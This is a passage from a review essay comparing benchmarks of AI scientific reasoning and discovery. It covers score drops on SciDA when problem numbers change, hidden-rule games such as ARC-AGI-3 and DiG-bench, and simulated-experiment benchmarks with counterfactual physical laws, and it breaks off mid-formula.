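### How far the scores fell

Each model attempted the problems once with their original numbers and once with each of five random sets of numbers. The results below are percentages for models from 2024 and 2025 and are now mainly of historical interest.

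| Model | Original numbers | New numbers | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 52.2 | 36.9 | 15.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, with code | 49.8 | 38.3 | 11.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, without code | 46.1 | 27.0 | 19.1 |
| GPT-4o, August 2024 version | 25.8 | 10.4 | 15.4 |

With nearly a thousand problems and five draws of each, chance cannot explain drops of this size. They also varied greatly by subject:

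| Subject | o3, original | o3, new | GPT-4o, original | GPT-4o, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 82.3 | 49.7 | 57.8 | 30.2 |
| Chemistry | 49.0 | 32.7 | 19.0 | 11.3 |
| Physics | 37.4 | 28.3 | 19.8 | 5.9 |
| Mathematics | 55.2 | 41.7 | 20.6 | 5.8 |

In *SciDA*'s breakdown by subject, biology scores fell by the most points for all 13 models. The paper nevertheless states that mathematics was affected most, followed by physics, and suggests that models had memorised the classic numbers that recur in these subjects. GPT-4o's relative losses fit that claim, since it lost 72% of its score in mathematics and 48% in biology, but o3 lost only 24% in mathematics and 40% in biology.

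The memorisation theory does not predict this result. Biology and chemistry had a higher share of private or original problems than the other subjects, so models are less likely to have seen the answers. If memorised answers caused the drop, biology scores should have fallen comparatively little.

### Memorised numbers or harder arithmetic?

SciDA presents the drops as strong evidence of widespread contamination. But besides being absent from the models' training data, the new numbers are usually less tidy than the old ones. In the spring problem, most people can take the square root of 0.01 in their heads, but not that of 3.17/412.

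The team manually checked wrong answers from o3 and one version of GPT-4o on up to 50 problems per subject. Outside biology, at least two-thirds of the errors were calculation errors, which included arithmetic slips, confused units and poor precision. In these cases the models had generally chosen a valid method. In biology, logical errors were almost as common as calculation errors.

The team also tested Gemini 2.5 Pro with a code interpreter, which lets it run programs to do calculations. The interpreter raised its score by 3.7 points on the original numbers and 11.3 points on the new ones, which cut the drop between the two by about 40%.

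Both findings show that arithmetic caused many of the failures on new numbers, but they don't explain why the models did better on the old ones. A model may have found the original calculation easy, or it may have remembered the answer without doing the calculation. In both cases it would make more calculation errors once the numbers changed, and a code interpreter would help it more. The findings count against the broader conclusion that models could not reason about the problems, because a model that sets up the right equation and then miscalculates a square root has done most of the reasoning.

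A better experiment would use new but equally tidy numbers. With m = 8 kg, k = 200 N/m and v₀ = 5 m/s, the square root is exactly 0.2 and the answer is 1 m. A model that had only remembered the old answer would do worse on this version than on the original, but one that merely struggles with untidy arithmetic would not. Testers could also count how often models give the old answer, 0.3 m, to the new problem, or report results on published and unpublished problems separately, but SciDA includes none of these checks.

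*GeoLaux* (2025), a benchmark of geometry problems, changed the numbers in 159 problems but kept the geometry the same. Scores did not change significantly, and models almost never gave the answers to the original versions, so memorised numbers mattered little, at least for those models and problems.

School mathematics offers a more detailed test. GSM-Symbolic takes 100 word problems from a well-known set and produces 50 variants of each with different names and numbers. Its makers found lower scores on the variants and took this as a sign that models lack genuine reasoning. Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, repeated the experiment with 20 of the original 25 models and found a statistically significant change in only eight. They also noticed that the variants tended to contain larger numbers. To correct for this, they gave each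 question a score for the size of its numbers:

γ = Σ log₁₀(n)

where the sum runs over every whole number n written in digits. A question containing 5 and 20 scores 2.0, and one containing 53 and 204 scores about 4.0. After this correction, the effect of the new variants was no longer significant in four of the eight models. When models wrote code instead of doing the sums themselves, large numbers no longer made a significant difference.

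For two of the eight models, Długosz and colleagues found no explanation except that the models were reproducing patterns from their training data. All 20 models tested were small and fairly old, so the exact proportions may not hold for newer ones. But the study shows that the same drop can have different causes in different models.

*Numerical Sensitivity and Robustness* (2025) provides evidence for memorisation from a different experiment. The researchers deleted the question from mathematics problems, leaving only the description of the situation. Models still gave the expected answer 20% to 40% of the time, and their reasoning matched their reasoning on the original problems, which suggests they had seen very similar problems. But the missing question is sometimes easy to guess. After reading about a block that slides into a spring, most physics students would expect to calculate the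 compression.

Another physics benchmark shows how a scoring rule can exaggerate the drop. *ABench-Physics* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2025) changed the numbers in 100 problems, found an average drop of 22.5 points and attributed it to reliance on memorisation. But a model earned credit for a changed problem only if it solved all three variants. Suppose a model has a 75% chance of solving any version of a problem, original or changed, and its errors are independent. It would solve all three variants only 0.75³ = 42% of the time, an apparent drop of 33 points even though the new numbers made no difference. Real errors are not independent, because models tend to fail repeatedly on the same hard problems, so the artificial drop would be smaller. Still, the scoring rule alone could produce a drop as large as Gemini 2.5 Pro's, from 75% to 53%. SciDA avoids this problem by averaging scores over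 its five draws.

SciDA's score drops combine the effects of memorised answers, harder arithmetic and possibly some faulty answer programs. Nobody has worked out how much each contributes, so the drops are not a measure of contamination.

### Do the two benchmarks rank models alike?

Eight models appear in both KORGym and SciDA, so the published scores allow a rough version of the comparison that SciDA omits. The SciDA columns show percentage scores on problems with new numbers, and Gemini's scores are from runs without code. The two papers sometimes tested different releases of the same model.

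| Model | KORGym average | SciDA, all subjects | SciDA, mathematics | SciDA, chemistry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 82 | 22.2 | 25.7 | 16.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79 | 27.0 | 27.9 | 22.2 |
| o1 | 73 | 26.7 | 32.8 | 18.8 |
| Doubao 1.5 thinking | 72 | 34.9 | 36.1 | 32.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 71 | 32.8 | 32.0 | 33.2 |
| Claude 3.7 thinking | 62 | 28.9 | 22.1 | 29.9 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 42 | 23.6 | 19.3 | 24.8 |
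| GPT-4o | 22 | 12.1 | 6.8 | 12.7 |

The Spearman rank correlation between KORGym and SciDA is only 0.14, where 1 means that both tests rank the models in the same order and about 0 means that the orders are unrelated. By SciDA subject, the correlation is 0.60 for mathematics, 0.14 for physics, −0.10 for chemistry and −0.14 for biology. Eight models are too few to estimate these correlations precisely, and removing o3-mini alone raises the overall correlation to 0.46.

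o3-mini beats Claude 3.7 by 20 points in KORGym's games and by a few points in SciDA's mathematics, but Claude scores nearly twice as high in chemistry. One plausible explanation is that o3-mini, which OpenAI built as a small, cheap reasoning model, reasons well but has less factual knowledge. This result could support either KORGym or SciDA's objection to games. The games arguably reveal reasoning ability that a chemistry test would hide, but a chemist who chose between these two models by KORGym score would have picked the one that is weaker in chemistry.

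### Science problems without experiments

SciDA has the scientific content and exact calculation that games lack, but it is hardly more realistic. The spring problem includes exactly the facts the solver needs. Its values are exact and its floor is frictionless, so it is arguably a toy problem too. In Wordle, the player at least decides which test to run next, but in SciDA the model replies once and receives no new information. It never has to choose what to measure, judge whether a reading is faulty or propose its own hypothesis.

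*PhysMent* (2026) makes this objection to question sets such as GPQA, which it describes as fully specified problems that require no experimental intervention. That description also fits SciDA, though the paper doesn't discuss it. *Benchmarking LLM abilities on postdoc-level natural science problems* (2026) makes the related point that tests with reference answers score the quality of an answer, whereas researchers often need a method that works on data they haven't seen yet. Neither paper defends games, and if rigour means resemblance to research, both objections count against KORGym as well as SciDA.

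SciDA's claim to be the first "contamination-proof" benchmark of scientific reasoning is also too strong. *SciEval*, which the SciDA team cites, already had a "dynamic" subset designed to prevent leaks. Changing the numbers in a problem, like changing the secret word in Wordle, makes a memorised answer useless, but a model can still apply a memorised method. *Line Goes Up?* (2025) makes this argument about dynamic tests in general.

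No later paper appears to have tested SciDA's criticism of KORGym directly, but several have developed SciDA's idea of generating science problems. *SymPyBench* (Imani, Moon and colleagues, 2026) scaled it up to 15,000 university-level physics problems, each with code that computes the answer. *PHYRD* (2026) changes the theoretical conditions of a published derivation, not just its numbers, to address the weakness that *Line Goes Up?* points out. In the spring problem, for example, the spring could push back with a force of kx³. The stored energy would then be ¼kx⁴, so the formula for an ordinary spring would give the wrong answer and the model would have to derive x = (2mv₀²/k)^¼.

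A simulator can also generate new arrangements of pulleys, springs and colliding objects. *Solving Physics Olympiad via Reinforcement Learning on Physics Simulators* (2026) reports a rank correlation of 0.79 between models' scores on questions generated this way and their scores on mechanics problems from the International Physics Olympiad. SciDA offers no comparable evidence that its scores predict performance beyond its own problems. Tingjia Miao, SciDA's other lead author, has since co-authored *PRL-Bench* (Zhang, Tan and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark closer to real research that tests models on frontier physics.

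Nobody seems to have published SciDA scores for models released in 2026, but results from the olympiads themselves suggest that SciDA would be much easier for these models. *ScienceArena* (Zhao, Shi and colleagues, 2026) tested fourteen models on recent contests in physics, chemistry and biology. Six scored 29.75 out of 30 on the theory paper of the July 2026 International Physics Olympiad, so a physics test at this level can no longer separate the best models. All fourteen dated from May 2026 or earlier, so they are unlikely to have memorised the answers. The scores are not directly comparable with SciDA's, since *ScienceArena* used a language model to judge answers and gave marks for partial solutions.

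SciDA cannot test most of the models' remaining weaknesses. They earned 78.4% of the marks in physical chemistry, which involves a lot of calculation, but only 34.7% in stereochemistry, the study of how atoms are arranged in space. Many stereochemistry questions require drawing a molecule, and SciDA accepts only numbers. In biology, the models earned 91.4% in biochemistry and 64.3% in interpreting experimental data. Zhao and colleagues left out the experimental exams because they require physical apparatus and supervision.

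## The case for games with hidden rules as tests of discovery

A model that solves the spring problem can recall from its training how springs behave. Robert Hooke, who established the law of springs in the seventeenth century, had to hang weights on them and measure how far they stretched. Some researchers consider finding unknown rules by experiment the core of science, and think it is best measured in invented worlds where knowing scientific facts doesn't help the player.

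The comparison between games and research is older than language models. In Eleusis, a card game that Robert Abbott designed in the 1950s, one player invents a secret rule about which cards are allowed, and the others try to work it out by playing cards. The rule stands for a law of nature, and each card played stands for an experiment. Louapre (2026), in *Can LLMs Play the Game of Science*, tested 12 language models on a game based on Eleusis and called it "a microcosm of the scientific method".

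*DiG-bench* (Battleday, Sandbrink and colleagues, 2026) defines discovery as finding and making sense of unexplained regularities in a way that helps to summarise past observations and reason about new situations. A player who replaces a record of fifty moves with one rule, and uses it to predict the fifty-first, has made a discovery in this sense. *DiG-bench* leaves science out for much the same reason as KORGym. In a simulated laboratory like DiscoveryWorld's, a model may find the right law simply by remembering it.

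Unlike KORGym, which states the rules, a hidden-rule game leaves the player to discover them, and often the goal too, by acting.

### ARC-AGI-3: grid worlds without instructions

The best-known benchmark of this kind is *ARC-AGI-3*, which has 135 games, 25 of them public (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026). The model sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. Depending on the game, it can press up to five keys, undo a move or select a cell. The prompt tells the model to win but doesn't explain what winning involves. In the public game bp35, for example, the model has to find out that gravity can pull upwards and that clicking a green support removes it.

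The benchmark targets four abilities. Exploration means acting to obtain information that the game doesn't provide by default. Modelling means turning observations into an account of the game that predicts what will happen next. Goal-setting means working out which state to aim for. Planning and execution means reaching that state and changing course when something unexpected happens.

The designers allowed only what psychologists call core knowledge, which is a basic grasp of objects, geometry, simple physics and the fact that some things pursue goals. They excluded words, numbers and conventions such as green meaning "go". To keep the games different from one another, they checked whether one program could solve two games and be at most half as long as two separate solutions combined. They also required that random play solve a level no more than once in 10,000 attempts, with some leniency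 for the easy opening levels. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Preview 30-Day Learnings* reports that random search could beat some of the games in an early preview, which gave the designers reason to check for this.

These precautions keep out scientific facts but not all outside knowledge. Liu, Warrier and colleagues (2026), in *How Humans Learn Unfamiliar Worlds*, recorded 64 people thinking aloud as they played the public games, and compared them with published runs by language-model agents. In about a quarter of the successful human runs, the player drew an analogy with something outside the game. One player took an object for a teleport pipe from the Mario games, then dropped the idea when it didn't work. The agents drew such analogies in 22% of their successful runs, likening one game to peg solitaire and another to the electronic puzzle Lights Out. People recognised 4% of the games' mechanisms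 before seeing them in action, while the agents recognised between 7% and 11%, depending on the system. Experience of other games therefore helps a player somewhat, but most of the rules still had to be learned by playing.

### What "solvable by humans" means

ARC Prize invited members of the public to a testing centre in San Francisco and paid them about $130 for a 90-minute session, plus $5 for every game they solved. Around ten people tried each game, with no instructions and only one attempt. A game could enter the benchmark only if at least two of them completed every level.

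On this basis, ARC Prize describes the benchmark as 100% solvable by humans, though this doesn't mean that a typical person can solve every game. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* lists results for the 25 public games, which total 145 complete solutions in 342 attempts, or 42%. All ten players who tried the easiest game solved it, but only 2 of 14 solved bp35. The private games are harder by design, so people probably solve them less often.

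### The scoring rule

ARC-AGI-3 scores a model by how few actions it needs compared with a person, a measure called Relative Human Action Efficiency, or RHAE. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology* gives the score for a completed level as

level score = (human baseline actions / AI actions)²

with a maximum of 1.15. An unfinished level scores zero. Suppose the human baseline for a level is 30 actions and the model takes 60. The ratio is 0.5 and the level score is 0.25. Squaring makes wasted actions expensive, because a model that takes twice as many actions as the baseline loses three quarters of the score instead of half.

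A game's score is the average of its level scores weighted by level number, so the later and harder levels count more. In the following invented example, the model fails the last of five levels.

| Level (and weight) | Human baseline | Model's actions | Level score | Weight × score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 8 | 1.15 (reduced from 1.56) | 1.15 |
| 2 | 20 | 20 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 3 | 30 | 60 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
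| 4 | 40 | 50 | 0.64 | 2.56 |
| 5 | 50 | not completed | 0 | 0 |

The weighted scores add up to 6.46 and the weights to 15, so the game score is 43.1%. The model could not have scored more than (1 + 2 + 3 + 4) / 15 = 66.7%, however efficiently it had played the first four levels. The benchmark score is the average over all games. The equation in the *ARC-AGI-3* technical report instead applies the limit of 1.15 before squaring, which would allow a level score of 1.32, although the report's text also gives 115% as the maximum.

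The baseline for a level is the median number of actions among the people who completed it on their first attempt, so people who got stuck don't affect it. When an even number of people did so, the baseline is the higher of the two middle action counts. Only two players finished the last level of bp35, so its baseline would be the higher of their two counts.

ARC Prize originally used the second-best player as the baseline instead. It changed the rule after finding a level where an unlucky early choice could make the lowest possible number of actions unattainable, however well the player did afterwards. If an exceptional run set the baseline, such a choice could ruin a score meant to measure reasoning.

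Only moves in the game count as actions, so a model can reason for an hour or run its own programs between moves without losing points. In its official tests, ARC Prize stops a model once it has used five times the human number of actions on a level, so a completed level scores at least (1/5)² = 4%.

When ARC-AGI-3 came out in March 2026, the leading models scored below 1%. By November, according to ARC Prize's *Results*, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 had reached 100%, although scores on this benchmark depend heavily on the software around the model.

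### DiG-bench: hidden rules in a line of text

Battleday and colleagues' main complaint about ARC-AGI-3 is that a model can fail a game on a 64-by-64 grid because it misreads the picture, even if it could easily have found the rules. Their own benchmark, DiG-bench ("Discovery in Games"), appeared in August 2026 and uses only text. A game state is a short string of characters, usually on one line, and an action is a single character. Human experts wrote all 70 games by hand. The team published 21 and kept the rest private.

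Each game has between 1 and 16 levels. The player has limited lives and a limited number of steps per level, and isn't told the rules or how to win a level. The rules can be strange. In one game, lilies grow only on the graves of roses. In another, stepping over an underscore reverses the order in which the player must reach the goals.

Many games also have a "creative mode", a sandbox where the player can experiment without using up the level's steps. The sandbox usually starts from a different position than the level, so the player can't work out a winning sequence there and copy it. The player has to learn a principle and apply it in the level.

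Game P-21 illustrates how this works:

1. On level 2, the player learns that activating an object shown as "n" while holding it builds a bridge.
2. Level 3 has a barrier three characters wide, "vvv", and the bridge is too short to cross it.
3. The player enters creative mode, tries things out and finds that standing on the symbol "~" triples the effect of an action.
4. Back in the real level, the player can no longer win from the current position, and so waits until the steps run out and the level restarts.
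5. On the second attempt, the player carries the "~" to the barrier, stands on it, activates the "n" and crosses a bridge three times as long to the goal, "g".

Level 3 contains no hint that "~" matters, so a player who only tried moves that led towards the goal might never find out. From the experiment in step 3, the player also learns something more general than a route through the level, because they can use the tripling effect elsewhere.

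Some of DiG-bench's games also draw on outside knowledge. One uses knights and knaves, the truth-tellers and liars from well-known logic puzzles, but here knaves tell the truth when they are outnumbered. In another, the sliders control rate constants, a concept from chemistry. A player who recognises these ideas can start with better guesses, even though the rules are new.

### Results with a plain harness

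Battleday and colleagues tested eight models with a basic harness, which adds each new game state to the conversation and prompts the model for one action. Anthropic's Opus 5 won 50 of the 70 games, while Qwen 3.6 27B, a much smaller model from Alibaba, won one.

Of the 70 games, 57 were won by at least one of the eight models. These included 48 of the 50 games in the five easier tiers, but only 9 of the 20 in the two hardest. The makers had assigned games to tiers by how hard machines found them, so a decline from tier to tier is built into the design and doesn't show which features make a game hard.

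Newer models have done better. *Schema* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra, at its highest reasoning setting, won 19 of the 21 public games in the basic harness.

Most of the original results come from one run per game, so luck affects the totals. If Opus 5 played all 70 games again, its total would probably stay within about seven games of 50, even if chance had the largest influence possible at that success rate. The gap between Opus 5 and Qwen is far too large to be luck, but a gap of three or four games would be weak evidence that one model is better than another.

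The comparison with humans is also uneven. For each game, at least one person won on a first attempt, but Battleday and colleagues recruited many of their players through puzzle-solving communities and academic contacts, and some played for over an hour. They used the results only to confirm that people could win the games. Comparing the humans' 70 wins with Opus 5's 50 means comparing the best of many motivated players with one model that usually had a single try. The eight models' combined total of 57 is a fairer comparison, and is still below the human total.

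### What changed when the model knew the rules

A model might lose these games because it plans badly or loses track of a long history, rather than because it can't find the rules. To check, Battleday and colleagues ran Gemini 3.1 Pro again with a short description of each game's rules and winning conditions, but no strategies or sequences of moves. Gemini won 69 of the 70 games with this description, up from 18 without it.

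In the remaining game, Gemini completed seven of the eight levels when given the rules and two without them. With the rules, it also almost stopped using creative mode, as one would expect if it had mainly used the sandbox to look for rules. A change from 18 to 69 is too large to be due to chance. The experiment is good evidence that Gemini could carry out the necessary plans and that its main difficulty was finding the rules.

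The description contained both the rules and the goal, though, so the result can't show which of them was harder to find. It also can't show whether Gemini chose uninformative experiments or drew the wrong conclusions from good ones. When Fan and colleagues gave models all the possible evidence in their question-asking games, scores barely changed, which suggested that drawing conclusions was the harder part there. A similar test for DiG-bench would give a model the record of a successful player's experiments and ask it to finish the game.

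Part of the gain may also have come from shorter games. A model that knows the rules needs less trial and error, so it has less history to keep track of. Battleday and colleagues had the impression that Gemini played worse as its history grew. They could test this by supplying the rules only after the model had explored for a few hundred steps.

For a weaker model, the rules may not be the main obstacle at all. Ning, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Witness*, ran a similar experiment with puzzles in which the player draws a path across a grid and must discover what makes a path valid. They used a version of RHAE that covers the first five levels of each game:

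| Model | Without the rules | With the rules |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 | 59.9 | 97.8 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 8.0 | 10.1 |

Opus 5 solved every level in the experiment when given the rules. Qwen still failed most of the time, so it had trouble applying the rules as well as finding them. Low scores on a hidden-rule game can therefore have different causes in different models, and testers need to run a version with the rules supplied before they can attribute a low score to a failure of discovery.

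These experiments show what makes the games hard for a given model, but they cannot show that finding rules in a game resembles finding them in research. That link rests on analogy. Ning and colleagues provide some evidence that the skill extends beyond their own puzzles. After they trained a Qwen model on a separate set of hidden-rule games, its scores on four outside tests of discovery-related reasoning rose by an average of 4.1 percentage points. But those tests were also benchmarks, and a smaller model did not improve on the puzzles after the same training.

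### Should a test penalise extra steps?

ARC-AGI-3 counts every move, including experiments, towards the total that determines the score, while DiG-bench doesn't penalise extra steps within the limit.

ARC Prize counts actions for practical reasons. A program may eventually win by trying thousands of moves without understanding anything, and the number of actions reveals this. Efficient exploration also matters outside games, where a trial may cost money or damage equipment. Counting actions also allows a direct comparison between people and machines.

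Battleday and colleagues want to test whether a player can set up informative situations that aren't steps toward the goal. The search for the tripling effect in P-21 is an example. A model that expects to lose points for every move has a reason to skip such experiments and try its best guess instead.

RHAE leaves room for exploration, because the people who set the baseline were exploring too. If they typically needed 20 moves to understand a level and 20 to complete it, a model can also spend 20 moves on experiments, and it loses points only if it takes more than 40 in total. The rule can still lower the score of a model that investigates more thoroughly than people do, for instance by checking a hypothesis a second time before relying on it, which is often good practice in research.

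The disagreement may matter less for ARC-AGI-3's current games than in principle. Liu and colleagues classified people's moves by purpose and found that only 9.1% served purely to gather information, while another 28.4% both gathered information and pursued a goal. The players were told to explain their thinking in detail rather than finish quickly, so fear of wasting moves is unlikely to explain the low figure. More likely, players of these games learn most of what they need while pursuing the goal.

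Step counts also don't always separate people from models. On the DiG-bench levels that both humans and Gemini 3.1 Pro completed, people averaged 49 steps and Gemini averaged 46. Battleday and colleagues also converted five public ARC-AGI-3 games into text. Gemini completed every level, averaging 29 steps to people's 47, although the medians were almost equal. The same model had scored 0.4% on ARC-AGI-3's private games in March. Battleday and colleagues consider their results consistent with the idea that part of ARC-AGI-3's difficulty comes from factors such as visual perception. But the private games are harder than the public ones, and the text versions couldn't preserve all of the spatial logic, so comparing the two results exaggerates the effect of the format.

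Which scoring rule is better depends on how many experiments are practical in the work the test represents. A chemist with a small sample of a rare compound can make only a few attempts, so a test of that work should reward efficiency, as RHAE does. A researcher running simulations that need little compute can try thousands of variations and probably should. DiG-bench's creative mode suggests a compromise, in which testers report the win rate and the number of steps separately and let readers decide how much efficiency matters.

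### Rules that someone meant to be found

The most serious objection to both benchmarks is that their rules are few, exact, free of noise and meant to be found. Liu and colleagues counted 354 mechanisms in the 25 public ARC-AGI-3 games, or about 14 per game, and noted that a player can understand many of them from a single visible change nearby. The same action in the same state always has the same effect, and, as in Wordle, the feedback is never wrong. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* acknowledges that the games have "deterministic, closed-ended mechanics and goals" and don't represent the open-endedness of the real world.

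The makers also choose rules that people can find. ARC Prize tested 414 candidate games on people, and its developers watched recordings of players who got stuck, then revised the confusing parts. Early levels introduce ideas that later levels combine. Players can safely assume that a solution exists, that finding it takes minutes or hours rather than years, and that a strange symbol probably has a purpose. When they get something right, the next level appears. Scientists have none of these assurances. Hooke couldn't know in advance that springs follow a simple law, and many materials don't follow one.

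Supporters can reply that a controlled test has to leave things out. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 469*, describes tests like DiG-bench as attempts to isolate a prerequisite for creativity. On this view, a model that can't find a few exact rules in a game without noise is unlikely to find messier rules in noisy conditions. A low score would therefore be a warning, but passing would show only that the model meets the prerequisite. This defence is reasonable, but it makes the tests less useful as models improve. The best models now score at or near 100% on ARC-AGI-3, which leaves open how they handle everything the games omit.

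The defence also assumes that a model's ability to discover rules carries over from games to science. The *ARC-AGI-3* report casts doubt on this, arguing that the reasoning of current AI models, unlike that of people, depends on how well their training covered the subject. If so, a model might find rules easily in grid worlds and poorly in immunology, or the reverse. Removing scientific knowledge from a test would then change the ability being measured instead of isolating it. Battleday and colleagues similarly suspect that models do well on many of their games because developers now train them in a vast range of simulated environments, so that even a newly invented short game is close to something the model has practised.

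Designers could make hidden-rule games less artificial without adding scientific content. Liu and colleagues recommend delayed effects, which require a player to connect events many moves apart. They also point to AutumnBench, which already includes hidden states and random outcomes. *Benchmarking World-Model Learning with Environment-Level Queries* (2025) describes the benchmark's 43 environments and the separate questions players answer about what they have learned, such as what happened in a hidden part of a recording.

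Test designers could also include symbols that do nothing and levels that nobody can win, and give credit to a model that correctly reports which ones these are.

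## The case for simulated experiments with scientific content

Hidden-rule games require a model to experiment and SciDA has scientific content, but neither has both. Other benchmarks try to combine them through simulated experiments, in which the model chooses inputs to a program that stands in for a natural system and receives measurements. The model's moves are experiments, and the hidden rule is a scientific law. A model studying a pendulum, for instance, might set the length of the string and the mass of the bob, read off the period (the time for one full swing) and then submit a formula.

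Simulated experiments have the scientific content that games are criticized for lacking, and they let the model choose what to measure. But a model may simply remember the law instead of inferring it from measurements, a problem that hidden-rule games avoid. The benchmarks built since 2022 differ mostly in how they deal with this problem.

### From school science to anonymous variables

*ScienceWorld* (Wang, Jansen and colleagues, 2022) introduced a text-based world for elementary-school science experiments. According to *Coarse-to-Fine Grounded Memory for LLM Agent Planning* (2025), it has 30 types of task, such as boiling water or growing a plant, and simplified versions of heat, electricity, chemistry and biology. Models of the time could easily state the conductivity of a known material, but struggled when asked how they would find the conductivity of an unknown one. An agent with 1.5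 million parameters that learned by acting in the simulated world outperformed a model with 11 billion parameters that had learned from fixed text. Answering questions about experiments and carrying them out were therefore different skills, at least in 2022, although the small agent had the advantage of practising in the test environment.

ScienceWorld uses ordinary science that a modern model knows. *Towards a Belief-Based World Model for LLM Agents* (2026), which still uses the benchmark, notes that the only uncertainty is where the relevant objects are in a fixed ten-room house. A player mostly has to carry out a known procedure.

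*DiscoveryWorld* (Jansen, Côté and colleagues, 2024) tests agents on whole investigations. In each of its 120 tasks, an agent has to form hypotheses, run experiments, analyse the results and act on its conclusions. Expert human scientists found the harder tasks difficult but solvable, while strong agents of 2024 failed most of them. But an agent also spends many moves picking up and carrying objects, so a failure may have little to do with scientific competence.

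*BoxingGym* (Gandhi, Li and colleagues, 2025) drops the rooms and objects and has the language model describe an experiment. It then returns a result from one of ten statistical models taken from real science, on subjects such as animal growth, the spread of a disease and how people weigh delayed rewards. The results are partly random, as in most real experiments.

BoxingGym also added a way to grade the choice of experiment separately from the conclusion. The expected information gain of an experiment d is

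EIG(d) = average over possible results of (uncertainty before − uncertainty after)

where entropy measures the uncertainty. Suppose a disease spreads either slowly or fast, with equal probability, which amounts to 1 bit of uncertainty. Counting cases on day 1, when there is one case either way, gains nothing. If a count on day 10 points to the right speed 90% of the time, it leaves 0.47 bits of uncertainty, so its expected gain is 0.53 bits. A program can give credit for a good experiment in this way even if the model then misreads the result.

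BoxingGym tests a language model's conclusions by having it explain its findings to a "novice", a second model that hasn't seen the experiments, and measuring how well the novice predicts new results. All the language models tested, including GPT-4o, struggled with both designing experiments and finding good theories. Letting them write and fit statistical models did not reliably help.

Chen, Piękos and colleagues (2025), in *PhysGym*, measured how much models depend on what they already know. Their 97 physics problems come with four levels of information. At the first level, the model receives a full description of the physical situation, from which it could in principle derive the formula without any experiments. The second level removes the description but still explains what each variable means. The third leaves only ordinary variable names, such as m for mass, and the fourth replaces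 these with labels like "var_1". The model may run up to 100 experiments. These are the percentages of problems solved:

| Model | Full description | Variables explained | Names only | Anonymous variables |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 66.0 | 49.5 | 36.1 | 30.9 |
| o4-mini | 62.9 | 41.2 | 32.0 | 27.8 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 22.7 | 20.6 | 21.6 | 12.4 |

The equations are the same in every column, so about half of each model's success depended on the wording. Models ran more experiments when given less information. In the problems it solved, o4-mini averaged 7 experiments with the full description and 20 with anonymous variables, but the extra experiments made up for only part of the missing information.

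Chen and colleagues also found problems that a model solved when given little information but failed when given more. They take this as a sign that models use prior knowledge inconsistently, but chance could also explain it. All the success rates correspond to whole numbers of problems out of 97, which suggests one attempt per problem, and a model that solves a problem half the time will often show this pattern by chance.

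### Changing the laws of physics

Hiding the variable names stops a model from recognising a law, but it also removes most of the scientific content. *NewtonBench* (Zheng, Tam and colleagues, 2025) keeps the names and uses counterfactual laws, which are known scientific relations that a tester has altered so that recalling the textbook version gives the wrong answer.

Newton's law of gravitation, for example, gives the force between two masses as

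F = G m₁m₂ / r²

An altered version of Newton's law of gravitation might have r³ in place of r². The units of G must then include an extra factor of length to keep the equation consistent. A model can tell the two laws apart by doubling the distance, which reduces the force to a quarter under Newton's law and to an eighth under the altered one. Zheng and colleagues made 108 such laws from 12 real ones by changing exponents or replacing one operation with another, such as addition with multiplication.

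Each law appears in three settings. In the easiest, the model measures the quantity in the law directly. In the other two, the law is one part of a larger system. For example, the model might see only how an object moves and have to infer the force using other equations given in the prompt.

GPT-5, the best of the 11 models tested in 2025, found 75.9% of the laws overall. It found 90.3% of the least altered laws when it could measure them directly, but only 40.3% of the most altered laws in the most complex systems. The next best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, found 16.7% in that setting. Adding random error at a noise level of only 0.0001 lowered GPT-5-mini's accuracy by 12% to 16%, although its formulas still made fairly good numerical predictions.

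A tool for running code helped the weaker models and slightly hurt most of the stronger ones. Zheng and colleagues suggest that strong models used it to refine an early guess instead of looking for a better one, but describe their evidence as correlational. GPT-5 lost only 2.6 points, which could be chance, while Gemini 2.5 Flash lost nearly 10.

NewtonBench still gives the model a lot of information about the answer. *LLM-AutoSciLab* (Kabra, Abhyankar and colleagues, 2026) points out that the model already knows which variables matter. *DiscoverPhysics* (Wiemann, Smith and colleagues, 2026) says that NewtonBench only shifts the parameters of known laws. That criticism is a little unfair, since some of NewtonBench's alterations also change the operations, but a solver can usually start from the familiar formula and look for what has changed.

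DiscoverPhysics, released in May 2026, has 22 simulated worlds whose physics is harder to work out from textbook knowledge. In one, a force periodically reverses its sign, and others contain invisible particles or an extra dimension. The model places test particles, chooses when to measure their positions, and receives data with 5% noise. It then submits a short written explanation and a program that predicts how particles move. To pass a world, it needs a prediction error below 10% of the natural variation in the particles' paths and an explanation score of at least 0.9 out of 1. Another language model scores the explanation against criteria that experts wrote for each world.

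Claude Opus 4.7 passed 26.4% of the worlds in one attempt and 50% in five. GPT-5.5 had the lowest prediction error but passed fewer worlds, 21.7% in one attempt and 36.4% in five. Wiemann and colleagues interpret this as a tendency to fit the data without revising the underlying idea. The average explanation scores are weak evidence of a difference between the models, at 0.61 for Claude and 0.59 for GPT-5.5, each with a standard error of 0.03. Runs of different lengths provide better evidence, since GPT-5.5's explanations stopped improving after four rounds of experiments, while Claude's kept improving up to sixteen.

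The benchmark also includes the kind of control suggested earlier for Wordle, in which a program chooses the experiments at random. Both leading models did better with experiments they chose themselves, so the score partly measures experimental design. Choosing their own experiments made little difference to the open-source models' results.

### SciGame: two versions of every law

*SciGame* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2026) gives the same model the real law and an altered one under identical conditions, with and without data, which none of the benchmarks discussed so far does. Released in October 2026, it covers 20 historical laws, including Ohm's and Kepler's, and 24 relations from papers published between 30 April and 15 September 2026. Because those papers are so recent, models are unlikely to have learned the 24 relations in training.

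Every law has an original environment and a counterfactual one, with the same inputs, input ranges and measurements. In the original pendulum environment, the period is

T = 2.006 s × √(L / 1 m)

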